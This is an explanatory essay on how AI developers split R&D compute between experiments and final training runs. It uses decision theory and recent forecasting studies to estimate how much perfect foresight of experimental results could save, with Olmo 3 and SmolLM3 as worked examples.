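# Compute for Experiments and Compute for Training: What Perfect Foresight Would Save in AI Development

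## Two reasons to spend compute on a new AI model

Compute is the arithmetic that computer chips carry out to train or run an artificial intelligence model. AI companies use some of it to serve finished models to users. The compute they use to develop new models is called R&D compute, and it has two purposes. Developers use some runs to find out which designs, data and settings work, and other runs to produce the model they will put to use. A researcher who could predict the outcome of every experiment could skip the experiments but would still have to train the model. This limits the speedup that AI development could get from better predictions alone.

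Most of the discussion concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to improve the model's predictions. Weights are also called parameters, and a model with 32 billion of them is called a "32B" model.

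### From a small test to a released model

The largest companies publish little about how they build their models, so the clearest accounts come from smaller, open projects. Two useful examples are Olmo 3, a family of 7B and 32B models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and SmolLM3, a 3B model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open AI software.

A developer starts with a baseline, usually a design that has already worked for another team, and a list of changes that might improve it. The developer tests these with ablations, runs that remove or change one component to measure what it contributes. For SmolLM3, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the standard ablation trained a 1B model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia graphics processor (GPU). The team ran more than a hundred ablations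 because, in its experience, reasoning alone does not settle such questions. For instance, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, although one would expect it to help. Hugging Face attributes this to the papers being too specialised and too narrow in style.

Developers shrink these tests in two ways. They can keep the model at full size and cut the data, as Hugging Face did when it trained its 3B model on 100 billion tokens instead of the eventual 11 trillion. They can also shrink the model. The Chinese model Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active at a time, but its developers ran some of their ablations on a 3B model with half a billion active.

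Small runs give imperfect evidence about large ones. Hugging Face rules out a change that hurts at small scale, but before trusting a change that helps, it wants a longer run on a model closer to the final size. The Olmo team found that a small model may score no better than chance on maths or coding tests, so two versions look equally bad. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a finer measure, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which shows differences earlier.

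Next, developers do derisking runs, which are smaller rehearsals of the final training run, to catch problems before the large expense. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses the term for the experimental runs that prepare for the final one. Hugging Face uses "derisking" more broadly, for the habit of testing every change before adopting it.

Pretraining comes next and is the longest single run in most projects. The model is trained to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text. Olmo 3 32B was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took about nine and a half days on 512 H100s and another 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, which the Olmo team counts as part of making the base model. The first, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens rich in maths, code and question answering, and the second trained the model to handle long documents.

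Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, called rollouts, and a checking program or another model scores them. Training then shifts the weights towards the answers that scored well. Rollouts can be long, especially for models that write out their thinking before they answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports an average of more than 10,000 tokens per rollout for the Olmo 3 reasoning models.

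Throughout this process, the team evaluates saved copies of the weights (checkpoints) on benchmarks to decide which to carry forward, then tests again before release. For Olmo 3, evaluation took up a larger proportion of the compute during post-training, partly because reasoning models give long answers.

The final training run is the run, or chain of runs, that directly produced the model put to use, excluding earlier trials. The 32B reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished checkpoint, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Ettinger and colleagues say they spent that time largely applying their best recipe, which they had developed on models of 7B or smaller, so the 56 days exclude most of the work of finding that recipe.

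### Units

Three units recur in accounts of this work. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind that chips perform in training, and researchers state the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour, which is what compute logs record and what cloud companies charge for. Utilisation connects the two: it is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. The conversion that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use comes to this:

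GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

An H100 can reach about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second at the numerical precision used for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 32B was trained at roughly 41% utilisation, so one GPU-hour yielded about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Morrison and colleagues put its pretraining run at about 1.05 million GPU-hours, which would be about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

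*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes both the hardware-based method and another way to estimate the same number, from the model's parameters. A common rule of thumb for the second method is six FLOP per weight per token, which gives about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP for 32 billion weights and 5.5 trillion tokens. The hardware figure is higher, probably because the logged hours include time lost to crashes and restarts.

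Utilisation depends on the kind of work. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on a related chip and less for reinforcement learning, where most of the work is generating text. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the GPUs that updated the weights were idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for rollouts. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because of debugging, failed jobs and gaps between runs. A dollar or GPU-hour spent on experiments therefore yields fewer FLOP than one spent on final training, so the split of compute between the two depends on whether it is measured in dollars, GPU-hours or FLOP.

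### The test

We can sort most runs into one job or the other by asking whether the developer would still need to make the run if it already knew the result.

A run's compute can be classified by whether a developer who already knew the run's result would still need to do it. If not, the run uses information-gathering compute, because its purpose is to answer a question that a correct forecast would answer just as well. If the run would still be needed, it uses construction compute, which produces the weights of the successor (the next model the developer is building) or the training data for it. The "result" is what a run would show an observer, such as its final error rate, its benchmark scores, or the fact that it crashed on the third day, and doesn't include the file of weights. Perfect foresight is the imagined ability to know the result of any experiment before running it.

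Comparing two optimisers is clearly a use of compute to gather information. An optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors on each batch of text into changes to the weights. AdamW has long been the usual choice, and Kimi K2 used a newer one, MuonClip. Hugging Face lists the optimiser among the choices a team has to make before a large run and recommends testing any change to it. To choose between the two on the SmolLM3 set-up, a developer would train the same 1B model twice on the same 45 billion tokens, changing only the optimiser, at roughly 290 GPU-hours a run. It would probably need a few more runs to find a suitable learning rate (the size of the steps in which the weights change) for each optimiser. The developer would have no use for the small models themselves, so if it already knew which optimiser was better, it could skip all of these runs.

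The pretraining run of a released model, by contrast, is needed to produce the model itself. Suppose the Olmo team had known before it started that its finished 32B base model would score 80.6 on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and had also known every other score and the error rate throughout training. It would still have needed the same million or so GPU-hours to produce the model.

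The size of a run doesn't determine whether it is information gathering or construction. A very large experiment is still information gathering if nobody keeps its weights, while the final post-training of Olmo 3 32B Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, was construction even though it took only about 7,100 GPU-hours. The stage of development doesn't determine it either, since every stage includes trials. Tuning, routine tests and failed runs are harder to classify, because a single batch of runs can both answer a question and produce the weights that the developer keeps.

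### Where the question comes from

The distinction matters most in a dispute over how fast AI could improve itself. In the simplest model of that process, as Epoch AI describes it, AI systems that can do all of AI research find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Sceptics answer that machine learning is an empirical field. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which goes on to argue against the sceptics, explains their view that nobody can work out from first principles what will work, so someone has to run experiments, which take compute. Past a certain point, extra AI researchers would add little because the supply of chips would limit them. The usual reply is that better researchers would need fewer experiments, or less compute for each, because they would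 design them better, run them at smaller scale, and stop them as soon as the outcome was clear. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* gave both sides some support. They named compute for large experiments as a possible bottleneck and better experiment design as a possible gain, but there was doubt about how far many small experiments could replace a large one, since some algorithms work only at large scale.

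In the extreme case of this reply, a researcher with perfect foresight would run no experiments but would still have to pay to build the model. Skill at predicting results can therefore free only the part of the R&D budget spent on gathering information. This limit applies only to the argument from prediction. Forethought also points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. These efficiency gains can also make the final training run cheaper, which is a different saving from skipping experiments.

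The phrase "exploration rather than execution", in Denain and Wu's article for Epoch AI, is perhaps the closest published statement of this distinction. They write that if most R&D spending is exploration, a competitor who learns from the leading companies what works could match those companies' results for a fraction of the original cost. Such a competitor is about as close to having perfect foresight as anyone can be in practice, at least on questions that someone else has already paid to answer.

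Denain and Wu draw the line slightly differently, though. They separate final training runs from everything else, including the generation of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for training another. By the test above, generating data that go into the successor is construction, because a developer who knew how well the data would work would still have to generate them. This can take a lot of compute. The Olmo team spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating synthetic data, which Morrison and colleagues list separately from both the final runs and the development work. Those hours were on AMD chips and are not directly comparable with H100 hours. Treating all compute outside the final training run as information gathering would therefore overstate what foresight could save.

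### What "training compute" can mean

Writers use "training compute" for several different quantities. The narrowest common meaning is the final training run alone, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explicitly uses the term that way. By that measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute than the model before it, GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. A reader who confused the two quantities would get the direction of change wrong.

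In its broadest sense, the term means almost the same thing as all R&D compute. Press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending gave separate figures for training compute and research compute. Epoch AI adds the two together because outsiders do not know how OpenAI draws the line between them.

Rules for regulators and companies fall somewhere in between. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large AI developers set up, excludes discarded versions and branches of a model because information from them does not explicitly enter the final one. That comes fairly close to counting construction compute. The EU's AI Act uses cumulative compute and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. Both estimates above put Olmo 3 32B at between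 a tenth and a sixth of that threshold.

It is not obvious how far back a cumulative count of compute should go. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI notes that policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. Including BERT's own training raises DistilBERT's figure from about 3% to more than 100%.

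## What an experiment buys, and what foresight would remove

An experiment is worth something to a developer only if its result could change what the developer does next. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to work out how much it is worth. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, gave the classic account in "Information Value Theory" (1966). The method compares how well a decision turns out on average when the decision-maker knows the relevant fact beforehand with how well it turns out when they don't. The difference is the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI:

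EVPI = E[max over actions of U] − max over actions of E[U]

U is the value of the outcome, which depends on the action and the unknown fact. E is the average over everything the fact might be, weighted by probability. With knowledge, the developer learns the fact and then chooses the best action for it, whereas without knowledge it has to choose first. EVPI can't be negative, because a developer can always ignore what it has learned.

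### One choice between two recipes

Suppose a developer is choosing a training recipe for its next model and measures each recipe's worth in compute. A recipe is worth 1.3 if it produces as good a model as the standard recipe would with 1.3 times the compute. Recipe A is the standard one, so it is worth 1.0. Recipe B is new, with a 40% chance of being worth 1.3 and a 60% chance of being worth 0.8.

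A developer that doesn't know whether B is good gets 1.0 from choosing A and an average of 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.0 from choosing B. A developer that does know uses B when it is good and A when it isn't, for an average of 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.12. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference, 0.12, so no test of B, however reliable, is worth more than 12% of the compute of the final training run.

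The test has no value to a developer that already knows what B is worth. If it is sure that B is worth 1.3, it gets 1.3 with or without the test, and if it is sure that B is worth 0.8, it uses A and gets 1.0 either way. The test also has no value when its result can't change the developer's choice. If A were worth 1.4, the developer would use A whatever it learned about B.

Real tests make mistakes. Say a test gives the right verdict on B with probability q, whether B is good or bad, and the developer follows the verdict. It gains 0.3 when the test correctly approves a good B and loses 0.2 when the test wrongly approves a bad one. The value of the test is then

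0.4 × q × 0.3 − 0.6 × (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.12 × (2q − 1)

A coin toss (q = 0.5) is worth nothing, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.072, and a perfect test is worth the full 0.12.

A researcher's forecast works like a test that uses very little compute. A developer whose researchers can predict B correctly 80% of the time already has the 0.072, so a perfect experiment on top of the forecast adds at most 0.048. If that experiment uses compute worth 0.1, it is worth running for a developer with no idea about B but not for one with good forecasters. Imperfect foresight can therefore remove an experiment if it brings the value of the answer below the value of the compute needed to get it.

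### A whole programme in numbers

A real project involves many such choices. In an invented example, the final training run uses 1 unit of compute. The developer first does 20 small screening runs at 0.02 units each, then repeats the five most promising changes at a larger size for 0.1 units each, and does three derisking runs at 0.2 units each before the final run.

| | Screening runs | Follow-ups | Derisking runs | Final run | Total |
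|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgement | 20 (0.4) | 5 (0.5) | 3 (0.6) | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Better judgement | 10 (0.2) | 3 (0.3) | 2 (0.4) | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Perfect foresight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A developer with ordinary judgement uses 1.5 of 2.5 units of compute, or 60%, to gather information. A developer with perfect foresight would skip all 28 experiments and use only the 1.0 units needed for the final run.

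Better but imperfect judgement saves much less. In the middle row, the developer drops 13 of its 28 experiments, nearly half, but the total falls by only 24%. Most of the dropped runs are the smallest ones, and halving the screening saves no more than skipping a single derisking run. Predicting every screening run perfectly, but none of the larger runs, would only bring the total down to 2.1. Nearly all the evidence on forecasting comes from small experiments, where even perfect predictions would save relatively little compute.

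These numbers are made up, and the comparison assumes that the developer ends up with the same recipe in every row. With perfect foresight, checking an idea would take no compute, so the developer could consider thousands of ideas instead of 20 and would probably find a better recipe, although somebody would still have to think of the ideas.

Without perfect foresight, a developer can still reduce the compute it uses for experiments by forecasting results, choosing experiments that answer more questions, running them at a smaller scale, stopping them early, or picking a design that works whatever the answer is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, list versions of all these methods in the book's online supplement, under the heading *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design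 and run experiments?* They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but expect this to slow an AI much less than most people suppose.

### Forecasting the result

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well experts could predict which of two competing research ideas had worked better. The pairs came from conference papers, such as two methods for making a chatbot break its rules, and the better idea was the one that had won on most of a set of benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers, five per topic, judged 45 pairs about language processing. Their majority votes were right for 48.9% of the pairs, about the same as guessing at random. Using only the best expert on each topic, picked afterwards, raised this to 60%.

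Unmodified language models also did about as well as chance. The team then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of older ideas and gave it a search tool for earlier papers. This system scored 64.4% on the experts' 45 pairs and 77% on the full test set of 1,585. It beat the best experts by only two of the 45 pairs, which is weak evidence. The full-set result is stronger evidence, but published papers are a favourable test because ideas that failed outright are rarely published. On a set of 35 ideas from unpublished projects, the system scored 63.6%.

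Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave models the full code of two solutions and a written description of the data, and asked which solution was better. AI agents had written the solutions for MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle data-science contests. Over 18,438 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%, against 50.8% for a rule that always preferred the more complex solution. Ranking longer lists of solutions was harder, and the best solution came first in only 31% of rankings. An agent that used such predictions to discard candidates before running the rest still converged six times faster than one that relied on running its candidates, and its results were 6% better.

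Newer models have done better, even on a harder question. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja et al., 2026) tested whether models could predict the actual score that a change would produce. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes on eight MLE-bench tasks, half meant to help and half to hurt. Five models then predicted the outcomes from the task, the existing code and the proposed change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its predictions of how much the score would change had an R² of 0.49, where 1 would mean that they tracked the outcomes exactly and 0 that they didn't track them at all.

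All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This bias is a problem for developers, who are mostly looking for the rare large gain. Sometimes the forecast had the wrong sign. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was prompted for a change that would make a dog-breed classifier worse, it proposed making the penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 predicted that this would lower the score by 1.3 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.0.

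Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which ideas to run first but can't yet replace the runs. In the two-recipe example, a forecaster who is right 61.5% of the time would be worth roughly 0.028 of a final run, and one who is right 82% of the time would be worth roughly 0.077, compared with 0.12 for a perfect forecaster. These estimates are generous to the models because they assume that accuracy on Kaggle problems, with runs limited to 15 minutes, would carry over to a choice about a large training run.

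Some of the remaining error is noise that no forecaster could remove. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the results of earlier experiments in the same project. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Predicting that each experiment would repeat the project's last score gave an error of 0.608, and noise alone accounted for at least 0.211. The best models have closed half of the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of it by about October 2030, though this extends a fitted curve four years ahead.

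Perfect foresight would beat even a forecaster who had reached that noise floor, because it would also predict the random variation in each run. This matters little when choosing a recipe, since the developer wants whichever is better on average, but it would matter if a particular run were going to crash on its third day.

Forecasts take compute too. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 forecast better when it thought longer, with R² rising from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. The compute this takes is trivial compared with a derisking run, but may not be compared with a ten-minute screening run. Smaller, specialised predictors are one way to reduce it. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained on past runs that predicted outcomes better than two much larger general models and used at least 13 times less GPU time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast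 Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned models that need little compute match or beat the largest ones at comparing ideas, but it doesn't measure how much this would help a working research project.

### Choosing more telling experiments

A researcher who can't predict a result can still choose which question to ask. EVPI is highest for questions where the developer is unsure of the answer and the options differ a lot. If recipe B had only a 5% chance of being good, the answer would be worth 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, which is less than the compute for one screening run, and part of a good researcher's skill is skipping experiments like that.

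Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure experimental taste, their term for this skill together with the ability to draw the right conclusions from results. The model under test describes experiments in words, and a coding agent, the same one for every participant, writes and runs them on a single H100 with a limit of 40 GPU-hours. On each of eight tasks, the model is compared with the best attempt from a group of 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needed.

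Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's compute, although the 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's older o1 had a multiplier of 0.07. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025; before that, it doubled every 14 months. Final scores, regardless of the compute used, have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.

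If a multiplier of 2.3 carried over to the invented programme, the 1.5 of information-gathering compute would fall to about 0.65 and the total to 1.65. There are several reasons to doubt that it would carry over fully. Each TasteVal task fits on one chip and has a clear score that takes minutes to compute, and the researcher receives the problem ready-made. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. They also measured experiments run one after another, whereas a large company runs many at once and so has fewer chances to learn from one before designing the next.

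The transcripts show where the models still waste compute. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied from run to run and ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed. It also tended to pack several training runs into one experiment and so rarely gave up on an idea partway through.

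### Smaller runs and early stops

Experiments on small models take little compute and usually identify the better option. For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 different mixtures of training text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and checked how often a small model picked the better of two mixtures for the largest size. Rankings from a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, were right for about 80% of pairs. Because the team scaled the amount of text in proportion to the model, a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the compute of a full-size run. In the two-recipe example, a test that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.072, well above the 0.02 it takes to run.

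Magnusson and colleagues also found that checkpoints from partway through a larger run led to decisions as accurate as those from a smaller, completed run that used the same compute. Fitting a curve through several small model sizes and extrapolating did no better than ranking at one size. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute used.

The main objection to small experiments is that a method can beat the alternatives at small scale but not at large scale, or the other way round. The largest model in *DataDecide* had a billion parameters, far fewer than the models that companies sell, so the 80% may not hold for those. Small tests have clearly missed useful methods in some cases. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes where each token sits in the text, works well in large language models. In *Architectural Trade-offs in Small Language Models Under Compute Constraints* (2025), it didn't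 improve a small model, so a developer that kept only the changes that helped at that size would have rejected it.

Even when a small test picks the right winner, it can get the size of the gain wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM was 7.9 times less compute-efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times less at a higher level. A test at the lower level would have favoured the transformer but greatly understated the benefit of switching. The choice between two optimisers, Adam and the older SGD, seemed to make the same difference at every scale, so a small test would have been a good guide to the size of that difference.

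In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the trouble to poor tuning. Small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters, the values such as learning rate that a developer fixes before training. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings the team tried came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries a handful of settings may therefore compare a well-tuned method with a badly tuned one. With 4 or 16 settings per model size, the team couldn't see the usual smooth relation between size and performance, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately.

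Models of 4 million parameters train in under an hour on one GPU, so all 256 runs at that size would take less compute than one of Hugging Face's standard ablations for SmolLM3, which took about 290 GPU-hours. Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. With tuning this thorough, Lourie and colleagues found that placing these layers before each block instead of after it works better as models grow, a question the field had taken years to settle. They still warn against using small runs to predict exact scores at large scale, because small errors add up. Their method is meant for changes to the model, and they expect that research on training data will need different techniques.

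### Designs that work either way

Sometimes a developer can avoid the question. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests building something that works under all of one's best guesses about reality. Its example is the early GPS satellites, which carried two clock settings, one that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't, so nobody had to settle the physics before launch. The supplement also says that engineers change and test software constantly because testing is cheap, but think far harder before testing a space probe because each test is so expensive.

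In the two-recipe example, suppose the developer could build in a switch that uses B if B turns out well during training and A otherwise, and that the switch takes extra resources worth 0.05. The developer would then get 1.12 − 0.05 = 1.07 on average without any test. A perfect test would be worth only 0.05, the resources saved by leaving out the switch, instead of 0.12. A flexible design therefore makes most experiments pointless if it takes fewer resources than they do.

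Some choices in model training can be left open. A developer unsure which of two text collections is better can often train on a mixture, and one unsure how strongly to weight some component can sometimes let training set the weight. But a model has to have a particular number of layers, and a developer that trained two complete versions to keep its options open would use twice the compute on the final run. A flexible design also adds compute to the final run, which turns some information-gathering compute into construction compute, so foresight would save less.

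Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on physics to show how far thought can go without new data. In their supplement, they point out that Einstein's theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't, so careful thinkers could accept it years before the 1919 eclipse observations. Machine learning has no theory of comparable power, and in the results above, experts and models often make mistakes about quite simple changes. Perhaps a much more capable reasoner could find such a theory in the results that already exist. According to Bansal and colleagues, models so far do predict better when they see more past results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) sets up the forecasting problem this way, with a model using the records of earlier experiments to estimate the gain from a proposed change.

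### Where judgement comes from

The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut bases an objection on this dependence on past results. He argues that researchers build their judgement by watching experiments, their own and other people's. That judgement declines as they forget, and as the field moves on and what they learned applies less. A developer that ran far fewer experiments would therefore learn less, and its forecasts would get worse.

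His comparison with a stock of capital makes this easy to put into symbols. Let J be the stock of judgement, E the number of experiments in each development cycle, s the amount learned from each one, and d the fraction of J that goes out of date each cycle. The stock holds steady when what comes in equals what is lost:

s × E = d × J, so J = s × E ÷ d

In the invented programme, better judgement cut the experiments from 28 to 15. To maintain that judgement from one model to the next, the developer would have to learn nearly twice as much from each experiment as before. This calculation assumes that all experiments are equally instructive, which they aren't, but it shows why a one-off gain in judgement might not last.

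Wen and colleagues' results fit this picture reasonably well. Training on the outcomes of past ideas raised GPT-4.1's score from about 52% to 77%, so the model learned judgement from results. The same training raised the score of GPT-3.5, whose knowledge stopped in September 2021, only from 45% to 54%. Wen and colleagues suspect that its outdated knowledge was part of the reason, but GPT-3.5 was also a weaker model, and the test can't separate the two effects.

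AI systems might avoid the problem in ways that people can't. Sourbut allows that they could learn from a company's existing research logs, although much of what its researchers know is not written down. Copies of one model could also share what each of them learned, and a model can read far more results than a person can. Sourbut is more doubtful that extra reasoning about experiment design could replace experience, because he expects its returns to shrink quickly.

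The evidence on that point is limited. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. Its compute multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the work cost about 53% more, but the 95% interval for that factor was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved the multiplier.

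## Why a known result does not replace the training run

A training run produces a file of weights. The file for Olmo 3 32B holds about 32 billion numbers, which take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The numbers start random, and training changes them in many small updates. For each update, the training software compares the model's predictions on a batch of text with the real tokens and computes the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the right tokens higher probabilities. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. These values, one for each weight, form the gradient. The optimiser uses them to move every weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

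Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 1,024 passages of 8,192 tokens each, or about 8.4 million tokens per update, so pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 656,000 updates. With 1,024 H100s running at full speed, each update took roughly four seconds. The updates have to happen in order, because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous update.

Suppose a reliable forecaster tells a developer before the run that this recipe will reach a loss of 2.0. The developer can now decide whether the recipe is good enough, but it has none of the weights and cannot work them out from that one number. A forecast that recipe B will beat recipe A contains even less information, only one bit, while the weights take up about 500 billion bits.

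The recipe, the text and the random seed almost completely determine the weights, so in one sense the developer has all the information it needs before the run starts. What it lacks is the computation. Two 50-digit numbers determine their product, but anyone who wants the product still has to multiply them, and knowing roughly how large the answer will be doesn't change that. The "almost" is there because GPUs don't repeat a calculation exactly. In the tests for Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, AI agents that trained a small model twice with the same recipe and seed got slightly different losses. (Prime Intellect is a company that trains open AI models.)

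### Six operations per weight per token

The amount of computation depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from counting what happens to each weight. When the model makes a prediction, the weight multiplies one number and the result goes into a running sum, which makes two operations per token. Working backwards takes about four more, two to pass the error back through the layer and two to find the gradient for the weight itself. The earlier estimate for the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B comes from this sum:

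6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

Midtraining consisted of two parallel runs of 100 billion tokens each, whose weights the team then merged. The long-document stage used another 100 billion tokens. Together, these stages raise the total by only 5%, to about 1.11 × 10^24.

The formula leaves out some of the work, mainly the operations that compare tokens with one another. As a rough check, the Olmo team measured 1,960 tokens per second on each H100 at 41% utilisation, which comes to about 6.5 operations per weight per token. For Kimi K2, the formula counts only the active weights.

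The formula does not depend on what the developer knows, so foresight can shrink the final run only if it leads the developer to choose a smaller model, less text or a design that needs fewer operations.

### Three strengths of foresight

The possible savings therefore depend on what a developer foresees. The table compares three cases of foresight against a developer that has to find its recipe by experiment.

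| What the developer knows | Experiments | Final training run |
|---|---|---|
| Which existing recipe is best | None | Same size as after an ordinary search |
| The best recipe that could exist | None | Smaller, by an unknown amount |
| The weights themselves | None | None |

A developer that knows which existing recipe is best trains the same model on the same text as it would have after a search, so the formula gives the same answer.

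Knowing the best recipe is much more valuable, because it may be one that nobody has tried. It could reach the same loss with less text, or produce a better model with the same compute. The formula gives the same total compute for 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens as for 64 billion parameters and 2.75 trillion tokens, but the two models wouldn't be equally good. Researchers learned how to balance model size against the amount of text from work on a model called Chinchilla. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the new balance and the switch from LSTMs to transformers account for most of the gains reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Changing the balance takes no extra compute, so a developer that had known the right one earlier would have saved part of the compute it used for training.

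Perfect foresight doesn't supply this recipe by itself, because somebody still has to think of it.

Knowing the weights in advance would make all training unnecessary, but it is hard to separate from ordinary forecasting. A run's results could include any fact about the finished model, even the value of its first weight. Someone who could forecast each of the 32 billion weights in this way would have the whole model without training it. To rule this out, the definition of a result used here excludes the weights file.

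Researchers can estimate a model's final loss from smaller runs because it is an average over a great many predictions and changes fairly smoothly as models grow. But individual weights depend on the random numbers the run started from and on the order of the text, and nobody has a way to forecast billions of them without doing something close to the training. Forecasting them would also be a different task from the ones researchers have tested models on.

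### Doing the arithmetic by thought

In Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson gives an argument that enough thinking could replace the run, which he tentatively credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A neural network is only arithmetic, so an unlimited number of AI researchers could do the calculations in their heads. They could simulate every experiment, and by the same reasoning every training run, without using any of the company's compute for it.

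Davidson calls this a toy example that wouldn't be feasible in practice. He uses it against a formula that economists apply to production, in which labour and capital each limit what the other can do. For AI research, with labour and compute as the inputs, the formula can imply a ceiling on the speed of software progress. With one setting he considers, progress could speed up at most about 30 times, however many researchers joined. Davidson argues that if thinking can do the work of chips, there can't be a ceiling in the absolute limit.

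Doing the training arithmetic by thought alone is far out of reach. If all eight billion people on Earth did one addition or multiplication per second without rest, the pretraining of Olmo 3 32B would take them about four million years. AI systems think much faster, but they need chips to do it. A 32B model needs about 64 billion operations to write one token, because it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. Even if it worked out one step of the training arithmetic with each token, which is a generous assumption, it would use 64 billion operations to replace one.

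Even a reasoner that could do sums far more efficiently than by writing them out would need at least as much arithmetic as the training run if it simulated the run step by step. Its own hardware would have to carry out that arithmetic, so at best it would match the run's compute. If it found a way to get the weights with less arithmetic, that would be a better recipe, which belongs in the second row of the table.

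Davidson's point about the formula holds only if the reasoners' thinking counts as labour and uses no chips. That would be true of human researchers. AI researchers run on chips, possibly the same ones the company uses for training, so simulating a run moves the computation from training to the researchers' thinking and makes it much larger.

### A contest to shrink the training run

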